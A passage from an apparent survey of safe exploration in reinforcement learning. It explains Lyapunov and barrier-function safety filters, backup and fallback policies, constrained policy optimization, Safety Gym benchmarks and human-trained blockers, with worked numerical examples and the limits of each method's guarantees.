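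A controller therefore seems to exist that keeps the pole up and the cart in the zone with a comfortable margin. If so, the reported violations come from the learning process rather than the task. The agents had to learn without these equations, and an early mistake can take an agent out of the invariant region. Once $q$ has passed 0.5, the reward for keeping the pole up favours leaving the zone.

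### A Lyapunov function with a learned model

An engineer who knows the equations can calculate an invariant region in advance. If part of the dynamics is unknown, the agent can start in a small region known to be safe and enlarge it as it learns. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) does this with a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles at a goal state.

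A Lyapunov function $E$ is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$. Suppose the policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$E\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < E(x)$$

for every state other than the goal where $E(x)\le c$. A system that starts among these states can never leave them, because $E$ would have to rise above $c$, and it eventually settles at the goal.

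For a mechanical system, the energy is a natural choice for $E$. Another choice is the total future cost under the policy, if every state except the goal has a positive cost. Each step then lowers this total by that step's cost.

The agent doesn't know $f$ exactly, so it uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state as $\mu$, with uncertainty $\sigma$. If the true next state lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the estimate and $E$ changes by at most $L_E$ per unit of distance, the next value of $E$ is at most

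$$E\big(\mu(x,u)\big)+L_E\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

The program checks this bound at a finite grid of states and requires an extra margin to cover the states in between. Suppose $E$ is 4 at a grid point, its estimated value at the next state is 3, and the margin is 0.3. The grid point passes if the bound is below $4 - 0.3 = 3.7$. If the uncertainty adds 0.5, the bound is 3.5 and the point passes. If the uncertainty adds 0.8, the bound is 3.8 and the point fails until the agent has more data.

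To collect data, the agent chooses the most uncertain action among those for which the bound is at most $c$. This action may move the system away from the goal, but the system lands inside the region and the policy can bring it back. The new measurement reduces the uncertainty, so more states pass the check and the region can grow. Berkenkamp and his co-authors prove that, with high probability, an idealised version of the algorithm never leaves the true safe region and eventually finds the largest region that the chosen $E$ allows, up to a set accuracy.

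They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The agent's initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy was safe only in a small region. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the safe region was much larger and the neural-network policy performed far better.

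That zero depends on an initial policy that balances the pendulum near the top, and on uncertainty intervals that contain the true dynamics. The theory also requires a suitable $E$ and deterministic dynamics that change gradually. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical intervals were too wide to learn efficiently. With this setting, the intervals hold with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states together. The grid also becomes impractical for systems with many dimensions.

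### The safe region and the model limit each other

A better model allows a larger safe region, but the agent can improve the model only with data from the region it already considers safe. Yang and colleagues ask where this process ends. Their uncertain model gives, for each state and action, a set of next states that the agent cannot yet rule out. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

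- Every state in it satisfies the constraint.
- Every next state that the model allows has at least one action in the zone.

Their algorithm alternates between calculating the largest feasible zone for the current model and exploring that zone to narrow the model. Exploration reveals the exact result of every action inside the zone. To learn about actions outside it, the agent assumes that results change gradually, the same assumption SafeMDP makes about danger. If one state-action pair leads to position 5 and results differ by at most 1.73 per unit of distance between pairs, a pair at distance 1 from the first must lead to a position between 3.27 and 6.73.

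The process stops when the zone is the largest one the model allows and data from the zone cannot narrow the model any further. Yang and his co-authors call this the equilibrium of safe exploration. Narrowing the model as far as possible is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm rules out only the next states that a simpler test can exclude.

They tested it on three simulated tasks, each divided into a grid, and it committed no violations:

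| Task | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the true largest zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number braking problem | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The zero violations depend on an initial model that includes the true dynamics, a rate of change that isn't set too low, and at least one feasible zone for the agent to start in. In the braking and pendulum tasks, the researchers provided this zone by giving the agent the exact dynamics near the centre.

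The size of the final zone depends heavily on these settings. In the braking problem, the true maximum rate of change is 1.73. With the rate set to 1.9, the agent still found the whole zone, but at 2.0, a 16% overestimate, it stopped exploring almost immediately and found about 1% of the zone. Yang and his co-authors suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But finding a large zone this way doesn't show that the value is still high enough, and if it is too low, some of the zone may be dangerous.

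### Control barrier functions

A Lyapunov function makes a system settle at a goal, which is more than safety requires. A control barrier function only keeps it inside a region. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is at least 0 inside the region and negative outside, and requires every action to satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The system may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary $h$ may not fall at all. For this to work, every state in the region must have an action that meets the condition.

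In the braking example, the distance to the wall doesn't qualify as $h$ because its rate of change is $-v$, which the brakes cannot alter at once. Subtracting the braking distance solves this. For a car moving towards the wall with acceleration $u$,

$$h = d-\frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \dot{h} = -v\left(1+\frac{u}{a}\right)$$

Full braking ($u=-a$) makes $\dot{h}=0$, so an allowed action always exists. If $a=2$ and $\alpha=1$, a car moving at 2 m/s that is 3 metres from the wall may keep its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more when it is 2 metres away, and fully when it is 1 metre away.

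A safety filter uses this condition to correct the agent's actions. If an action breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that satisfies it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, do this with a single formula for a robot that sets its own velocity $w$:

$$w_{\text{safe}} = w+\frac{\max\{0,\,-\alpha h-\nabla h\cdot w\}}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\,\nabla h$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall, $\alpha$ is 1, and the agent wants to move at 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. The filter lowers the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

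The condition assumes continuous control, but a computer updates the action only at intervals. The CBF-RL paper proves that, under further assumptions, updating at intervals weakens the bound on $h$ by an amount that shrinks to zero as the intervals get shorter.

The paper's main question is whether an agent can learn from the filter and then work without it. During training, the filter corrects the agent's actions and a safety reward penalises actions that need correcting. The researchers tried each part separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts for the test:

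| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Both versions with a filter stayed safe throughout training. This result depends on the robot controlling its velocity directly, starting each run in a safe state, and knowing exactly where the obstacles are.

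When tested without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward. It had never experienced the results of its own unsafe actions, a bias that post-shields can also cause. The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without it by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. With random disturbances, the gap was larger, 91.7% versus 87.6%.

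The researchers then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Its full dynamics are too complicated for a simple barrier, so the researchers used simplified models. For obstacles, $h$ was the distance between the robot and a cylinder around the obstacle; for stairs, it was the distance between the moving foot and the next step's vertical face. After training in simulation, the real robot avoided obstacles without a filter, even when commanded to move into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier. These were demonstrations without a collision count, and because the robot learned in simulation, they are stronger evidence of a safe final policy than of safe exploration.

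### Barriers built from backup policies

Braking distance has a simple formula, but most systems have no equivalent, and a barrier designed without accounting for the motors' limits may require an impossible action. A backup barrier function avoids both problems by simulating an emergency manoeuvre. The designer provides a small backup set of states and a backup policy that can keep the system in that set forever. A state is safe if the backup policy can bring the system from there to the backup set within $T$ seconds without a violation on the way.

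For each state $x$, the program simulates the path $\phi(x,t)$ that the backup policy would take and calculates

$$h_*(x)=\min\left\{\min_{0\le t\le T} h_s\big(\phi(x,t)\big),\; h_b\big(\phi(x,T)\big)\right\}$$

where $h_s$ is at least 0 in permitted states and $h_b$ is at least 0 in the backup set. The whole expression is at least 0 only if the path stays within the permitted states and ends in the backup set. For the car, the backup set contains the states in which it is standing still and the backup policy is full braking. With $a$ at 2 and $T$ at 2 seconds, this reproduces the region from the braking formula for speeds up to 4 m/s. Faster cars need longer to stop, so the method treats them as unsafe even when they have enough room.

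With several backup policies, a state is safe if at least one of them can bring the system safely from there to a backup set, but the region of such states can still be small. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add a neural network as another backup policy and train it to enlarge the region. The network may perform badly at first without causing harm, because the program relies on it only in states from which it safely reaches a backup set in simulation. A filter on the task policy keeps the system inside the combined region, and a backup policy takes over if the filter finds no suitable action.

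They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limits on its torque, angle and speed. There were two backup sets, one around the upright position and one around the horizontal. The reward was highest at an angle of 0.8 radians, which lay outside the initial safe region. They compared three versions:

- An ordinary agent committed many violations.
- An agent with only the two fixed backup policies committed none but could not reach the best angle.
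- An agent that also trained the neural backup policy committed none and earned more. After 100 episodes, its safe region included the best angle.

The agent has zero violations because it has an exact model of the pendulum and backup policies that the researchers had already proved safe. Rabiee and Safari's method is given the dynamics and only has to learn how to use them. If the real pendulum were heavier than the simulated one, a manoeuvre that works in the simulation could fail.

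### Correcting actions with a learned linear model

An agent without equations can learn the effect of its actions from data. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, predict only the quantity that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. If this quantity is $c(s)$ in state $s$, its next value after action $a$ is approximately

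$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a$$

where a small neural network calculates $g(s)$ from the state. The effect can differ from state to state, but within each state it is proportional to the action. If the predicted value exceeds the limit $C$, a safety layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

$$a^*=a-\lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\}$$

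Suppose a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, $g$ is 0.1 and the agent chooses an action of 1. The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit, so $\lambda$ is 5 and the corrected action is 0.5. The predicted position is then 0.9, exactly at the limit.

This formula resembles the barrier filter, but its prediction is only approximate, and it can correct for only one constraint at a time. Most importantly, it accounts for only the next step. If the car in the braking example chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, full braking shortens its next move by only 0.01 metres, so a one-step correction near the wall comes too late. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions with long-term effects could make the problem unsolvable in general, but argue that in many physical systems one or a few corrected steps are enough if the limit leaves some slack.

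In their experiments, the safety layer therefore began correcting before the ball or spaceship reached the true boundary. It kept the ball between 0.1 and 0.9 when the permitted range was 0 to 1, and kept the spaceship 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. A fixed margin $m$ is enough only at speeds up to $\sqrt{2am}$. For the car, a 0.25-metre margin is enough at 1 m/s but not at 2 m/s.

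The experiments covered two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, each repeated ten times. Agents with the safety layer committed no violations while learning. Agents that instead received a penalty near the boundary committed many, at each of the six penalty distances tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept ending their episodes by hitting the walls.

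The count of zero violations excludes the data used to train the safety model. For each task, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending when the agent broke the constraint or ran out of time. They compare this to a real plant, where a cautious controller takes over at a conservative limit before any damage occurs. The result therefore depends on having such a controller or a simulator, and on margins wide enough for the speeds the agent reaches.

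The safety model's accuracy was also a poor guide to its usefulness. When the random action stayed the same throughout each episode, the model predicted better but the safety layer worked worse. A model can have a low average error on its training data and still be wrong about actions the agent later tries near a boundary.

### Random motion

The guarantees of Berkenkamp, of Rabiee and Safari, and of the equilibrium method all assume deterministic dynamics, but a rover that skids on sand may not arrive where its controller intends. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends Gaussian-process safe exploration to such cases. The robot knows the probability of each result of a move but not which places are dangerous, and it learns about danger from measurements at the places it visits.

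The discrete version lists states, as SafeMDP does, but treats a destination as safe only if every place the robot might reach on the way is safe and the robot can return from it. Returning requires an action with some chance of progress towards the known safe states and no chance of leaving the states the robot considers safe. An unlucky move then delays the return but doesn't prevent it.

They tested this version in 80 trials on eight maps. The robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.35 and otherwise drifted diagonally to either side. It reached its goal without a violation in every trial. The 2019 method of Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, which ignores random motion, committed violations in 65% of trials, even with an added check before each move.

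The result of zero violations assumes that the robot started in an invariant safe region, that the possible results of each move were known, and that danger changed gradually enough for the robot's estimates to hold. With only 80 trials, the true violation rate could also still be almost 4%.

A continuous version cannot list every place the robot might reach. Shinde and colleagues assume instead that the robot's final position follows a bell curve around its intended one, and they estimate the danger over the whole curve with a single calculation. They also drop the requirement that the robot can return. Each method made 425 runs, and the relaxed setting gradually reduced the robot's caution whenever it found nowhere to go:

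| Method | Reached the goal | Committed a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Method that ignores random motion | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Method that ignores random motion, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% |

Accounting for random motion prevented most of the violations but not all of them, whereas the discrete version had none. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process, which made the robot's estimates of danger too inaccurate.

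They also simulated a robot arm that had to push its way past containers without tipping any more than about 18 degrees. The containers looked alike but had different weights, and the arm treated its uncertainty about them as random motion. In 55 trials, an arm that assumed slightly less randomness had two violations and reached its goal 82% of the time. An arm that assumed slightly more had no violations and reached its goal 76% of the time. A difference of two trials is too small to show that the extra caution prevented violations.

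## Continuous control with learned estimates of danger

The methods for staying inside a safe region start from equations, a backup policy or known probabilities for the results of each move. Many robots have none of these. If a four-legged robot steers by camera images, nobody can write down its invariant safe region, so the agent has to estimate danger from the costs it incurs. It gets its first examples of danger by entering dangerous situations, and its estimates are least accurate in situations it has rarely met.

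### Constrained policy optimization

An agent can represent its policy as a neural network and improve it in rounds. In each round it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which changes to the network would raise the reward, and makes a small change. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) added a limit on expected cost to this procedure. It introduced the first general-purpose method of this kind with a guarantee about the cost in every round, whereas Lagrange multiplier methods guaranteed it only for the policy they converged to.

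The method (CPO) compares each action with the current policy's usual behaviour. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra cost. The next policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right]\le d, \quad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

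Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected discounted cost and $d$ is the budget. Both averages use the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the policies within distance $\delta$ of the current one form the trust region.

The trust region matters because a policy that acts differently also reaches different states, for which the agent has no data. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

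$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to the expected cost in any one state. With $\delta$ at 0.01, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\epsilon_C$ at 0.1, the new policy could exceed the budget by 140. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never be above 100, so in this case the guarantee excludes nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always stays within the budget if the first policy does, but its steps are too small to be practical.

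The working algorithm adds further approximations by estimating everything from a finite batch and treating the reward and cost as linear near the current policy. If no policy in the trust region seems to meet the budget, the current policy is already over it, and the agent takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. CPO kept the cost near its limit, and almost exactly at it for the simplest robot. A multiplier method was less steady. It kept a four-legged robot's cost roughly at the limit until the robot learned to run, at about round 350, when the cost jumped because the multiplier rose too slowly. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. A penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to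 earn any reward.

CPO can still violate its constraint early in training because a network with random initial weights may start over budget. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the update has a solution only if the trust region contains a policy within the budget. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) keeps every update solvable by projecting the new policy back towards the constraint, but the initial policy may still be over budget.

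Second, a batch may contain no examples of a rare danger, a problem that ViGIS-L also has. The estimated cost is then zero, so it does not steer the update away from the danger.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a second network that estimates the probability of future failure, so the agent can reject an action before taking it. Its training resembles the SARSA update. After each step, the program moves the estimate $Q_F(s,a)$ towards

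$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is a failure}\\ \gamma\,Q_F(s',a') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, the exact value is close to the probability that the agent eventually fails. If the threshold is 0.1 and the estimate for an action is 0.3, the agent has to choose another action. Achiam and colleagues used a related early warning in CPO. They increased the cost by the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors.

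An untrained critic has no failures to learn from. If its initial estimates of danger are low, the agent can take dangerous actions until enough of them have led to failures. If the estimates are high, the veto blocks nearly every action, including the safe ones that would correct the estimates.

A veto also favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates. Suppose 100 actions each have a true failure probability of 20%, and the critic's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 40%. A threshold of 10% allows 25 of these actions, and the critic underestimates the risk of each by at least half. More data narrows the spread, but the agent collects little data on actions it rarely takes.

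Critics can still work well in practice. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that critics have produced strong experimental results, including safe policies on real hardware, and mentions a version that limits the probability that an update breaks the constraint.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers often compare such methods on Safety Gym, a set of tasks from Ray and colleagues in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot can be Point (a simple robot that drives and turns), Car (which has wheels) or Doggo (which has four legs).

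*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* gives the rules for Point's goal task. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for coming within 0.3 units of its centre, after which the goal moves elsewhere. Vases and circular hazard zones lie at random positions. At each step, the cost is the sum of three possible charges:

- 1 if the robot collides with a vase
- 1 if a vase is moving faster than a set speed
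- 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone

The usual budget is an average total cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A robot that never touches a vase can therefore spend 2.5% of its time in hazard zones. As and colleagues trained their agents for 5 million steps, or 5,000 episodes. An agent that used exactly its budget in every episode would accumulate a total cost of 125,000 and still satisfy the constraint throughout training. Meeting this budget is therefore different from committing zero violations, which the bank robber and an agent with a classical shield achieve.

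The first baselines for Safety Gym in 2019 were the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, versions of both with Lagrange multipliers, and CPO. They easily solved the simplest tasks but not the hardest, according to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented a successor in *Safety-Gymnasium*. According to *SafeDreamer* (2023), the successor uses the Gymnasium programming interface and the MuJoCo physics engine. It also includes tasks in which simulated animals and humanoids must keep below a speed limit.

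Sun and colleagues compared five methods on eight of its tasks, with a budget of 25 and 10 million training steps. Their own method, FCPO, combines a trust region with a penalty, so an update has a solution even when the current policy is over budget. The table gives average scores after training for CPO and FCPO on six of the tasks:

| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | FCPO reward | FCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
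| Point, circling | 87.0 | 15.0 | 96.2 | 13.7 |
| Point, reaching a goal | 20.0 | 26.5 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
| Car, reaching a goal | 22.5 | 30.3 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,844 | 21.0 | 3,053 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 39.5 | 26.7 | 147.4 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,388 | 0.2 | 6,620 | 5.9 |

FCPO met the budget on six of the eight tasks. All five methods exceeded it on Point's goal task. On Car's goal task, the method with the lowest cost, 15.7, earned a slightly negative reward. No method had an average cost of zero on any task.

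The averages also don't show how widely results varied between test runs. CPO's cost on the circling task averaged 15.0, with a standard deviation of 59.2, so some runs must have gone far over 25.

These scores are for the trained policies and don't count violations during training. OpenAI introduced the *Safety Gym* suite in 2019 as a way to measure how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning. But Eckel and colleagues observe that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy.

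### ActSafe: exploring within a pessimistic limit

ActSafe, the method of As and colleagues, tries to keep every policy within the budget during learning. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, it learns a model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and it counts as plausible any dynamics within a set multiple of that uncertainty. A policy is safe if its expected cost stays within the budget even under the worst plausible dynamics:

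$$\mathcal{S}_n=\left\{\pi : \max_{f} J_C(\pi,f)\le d\right\}$$

In the first stage, the agent ignores the task and runs the safe policy that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. Suppose the budget is 25 and it can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Predicted cost | Worst plausible cost | Total uncertainty along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 23 | 8 |
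| C | 12 | 32 | 20 |

The agent runs B. Policy C would give it more information and has a lower predicted cost, but might exceed the budget. Data from B may narrow the range of predicted costs for C, and once C's worst plausible cost falls to 25 or less, the agent can run it. An agent that pursued only reward might never run B and so never learn that C is safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising the task reward under the same limit on worst plausible cost.

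As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The theorem's bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy and that the costs and dynamics change gradually. The dynamics must also belong to a class of functions for which a Gaussian process gives valid uncertainty intervals. Consistent with the two-building argument, As and colleagues consider safety unrealistic without prior knowledge.

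The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. Any action therefore has some tiny chance of pushing the system into an unsafe region, so in general no policy has a violation probability of exactly zero. As and colleagues note that the method extends to other kinds of noise, including bounded noise, under which a feasible policy can exist.

The first tests of ActSafe used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole, for ten episodes each. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever it turned too fast, and its budget was zero. The cart incurred a cost whenever it was more than 0.5 units from the centre, the same limit as in Westley and Rens's test. ActSafe incurred no costs during learning. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur costs, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

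For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and took the disagreement between them as the uncertainty. This version loses the guarantee in three places:

- Disagreement between networks need not cover the true dynamics.
- The agent doesn't search for the worst plausible dynamics. It adds a multiple of the disagreement to the cost, and the researchers choose the multiple by experiment.
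- The optimiser keeps its policies within the limit only if its estimates are right on average, which the researchers cannot ensure.

The agent also needs a warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which violations carry no penalty. The warm-up, which As and colleagues compare to collecting data under supervision, is 4% of the training steps, but it comes when the agent has learned least. Afterwards, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than CPO and two recent camera-based methods. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, one of the camera-based methods.

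Safety limits can also make exploration faster. In a cart-pole task where reward is rare, ActSafe had explored enough after 1 million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe was faster because it had a smaller region to explore, and that region contained the rewards.

### Handing control to a fallback policy

ActSafe may earn little reward during its first stage, because that stage ignores the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, which pursues the task from the start and relies on a fallback policy for safety. The fallback policy can come from a simulator or recorded data.

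At each step, the program adds the cost so far to a cautious forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes its chosen action and the fallback policy then takes over. The agent may take the action only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The forecast $Q$ adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 9 and there is no discounting. If the predicted future cost is 6 and the uncertainty adds 4, the total is 19 and the agent may act. In an unfamiliar state, the uncertainty might add 12 instead, which would bring the total to 27, and the fallback policy would choose the action. An agent with plenty of budget left can continue through unfamiliar states, because uncertainty alone doesn't trigger the switch.

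The agent trains its task policy inside the learned model, where it can do no damage. A simulated episode ends whenever this rule would switch to the fallback, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would collect from there. This encourages the agent to find routes that collect more reward without needing the fallback. In two tasks, agents trained without ending episodes this way continued to incur high costs.

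The SOOPER paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It also bounds the total reward lost during learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of policies after the first stage. SOOPER's guarantee requires a fallback that meets the budget under all the dynamics the agent initially considers possible, known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change, and intervals that contain the true dynamics. The neural-network version uses the same switching rule but again estimates uncertainty from disagreement between networks, so its intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics.

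On each of five simulated tasks with changed dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout training. Its reward was about equal to or higher than that of every other method that met the budget on the same task. The reported costs are averages over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the budget.

The researchers also trained a small remote-controlled race car in the real world, with a fallback from a simulator. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it learned to earn roughly twice as much reward as the fallback while its measured cost stayed within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch used less of the budget than a fast collision, and the car could have touched tyres while staying within the budget. The paper leaves high-probability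 limits on entering particular states to future work.

A fallback policy that encodes some knowledge of the task is more useful than one that only stops the agent. In a test with a smaller goal than the one the fallback was trained on, a hand-written braking policy also kept the agent within the budget, but the agent learned more slowly than with the trained fallback. Agents that had to learn the task policy from scratch did not learn it within 200 episodes.

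### Moving violations into a simulator

ActSafe's warm-up and SOOPER's fallback both need experience, which can come from a simulator, as in ViGIS-L's first phase. The agent can commit its early violations there, then start in the real world with a policy and a model that already reflect some of the dangers.

A teacher can prevent many of the accidents too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta and colleagues give the teacher a set of reset controllers that can take over when the learner gets too close to harm and return it to a safe state. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task itself. It learns which resets to use at each stage of training by observing how earlier learners progressed.

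In cliff walking, for example, one reset might move the agent back two cells and another might return it to the start. The short reset gives the agent more practice near the edge, while the long one penalizes it more for approaching the edge. Such resets are easy in a simulator. In the real world, the teacher needs a controller that reliably intervenes in time, such as a harness for a walking robot, and the learner must eventually behave safely without it.

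The main objection to simulation is that the simulator may be wrong about the thing that causes harm. In the braking example, the simulated car brakes at 2 m/s² and needs 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s. If the real car brakes at only 1.6 m/s², it needs 5 metres, and a policy that always leaves 4.5 metres will crash. Some environments are also hard to simulate at all. Ray and colleagues expected researchers to move towards training in the real world because interactions between people and AI systems are difficult to simulate.

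One response is to train for a range of possible environments. If the designer knows that the real braking rate is within 25% of the simulated one, a policy that leaves 5.4 metres is safe for the whole range. SOOPER's simulator-trained fallbacks use this idea. The researchers randomly vary properties such as motor strength and raise the cost wherever the varied simulations predict different next states. They trained three fallbacks for simulation gaps of different sizes, each with enough caution for its gap, and SOOPER stayed within the budget with all three.

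Staying cautious after the transfer also matters. In a Safety Gym task, As and colleagues trained agents for 300,000 steps and then changed the motors and the floor. Agents without ActSafe's pessimism and its constraint-keeping optimiser sometimes exceeded the budget afterwards. Pessimism did reduce the reward in some cases.

This reply still depends on knowing how wrong the simulator can be. SOOPER's theory assumes a limit on the difference between the simulated and real next states. If the real difference exceeds that limit, the fallback may be unsafe, and the agent could find this out only through the costs it incurs in the real world.

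## From small grids to games and language-model agents

A gridworld leaves out even more of the real world than a robot simulator does, so an algorithm's success on a small grid is weak evidence that it will be safe elsewhere. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that a set of test environments can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

### The island

In the suite's test of safe exploration, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step. At each step it also receives a safety reading, which is the number of moves to the nearest water. It should keep this reading above 0 both while it learns and afterwards.

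The island seems to meet the first two conditions for zero violations. The robot always moves in the direction it chooses, and it can reach the goal without getting wet. It also observes the whole grid as a table of numbers, with one value standing for water. An agent that knew the safety reading was the exact distance to the nearest water could work out which value that is after a few readings.

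The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use a side constraint, so they did not use the reading.

Each environment in the suite has a reward, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In one grid, an agent that takes the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out again. This lowers the performance score by 10 but not the reward. In four of the grids, both algorithms earned high rewards but did badly on performance.

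On the island, the two functions are identical, so the final score is the same for a robot that never entered the water and one that broke 100 times while learning the same policy. The paper therefore counts steps into the water separately.

### Human blocking in Atari games

A video game has too many possible screens for anyone to list the dangerous ones, but a person can often recognise danger on sight. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used this ability in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

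The program recorded each decision and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person. The researchers first set the Blocker to stop any action that looked even slightly dangerous, then relaxed the setting until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of training, another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The Blocker works like a shield, but it learns from examples instead of calculating risks from a model.

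Losing a game does no real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

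Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The three types of catastrophe are relatively easy to prevent, because the agent can avoid each of them at the last moment. But an overseer who reacted that late couldn't save a car that was already too close to a wall to stop.

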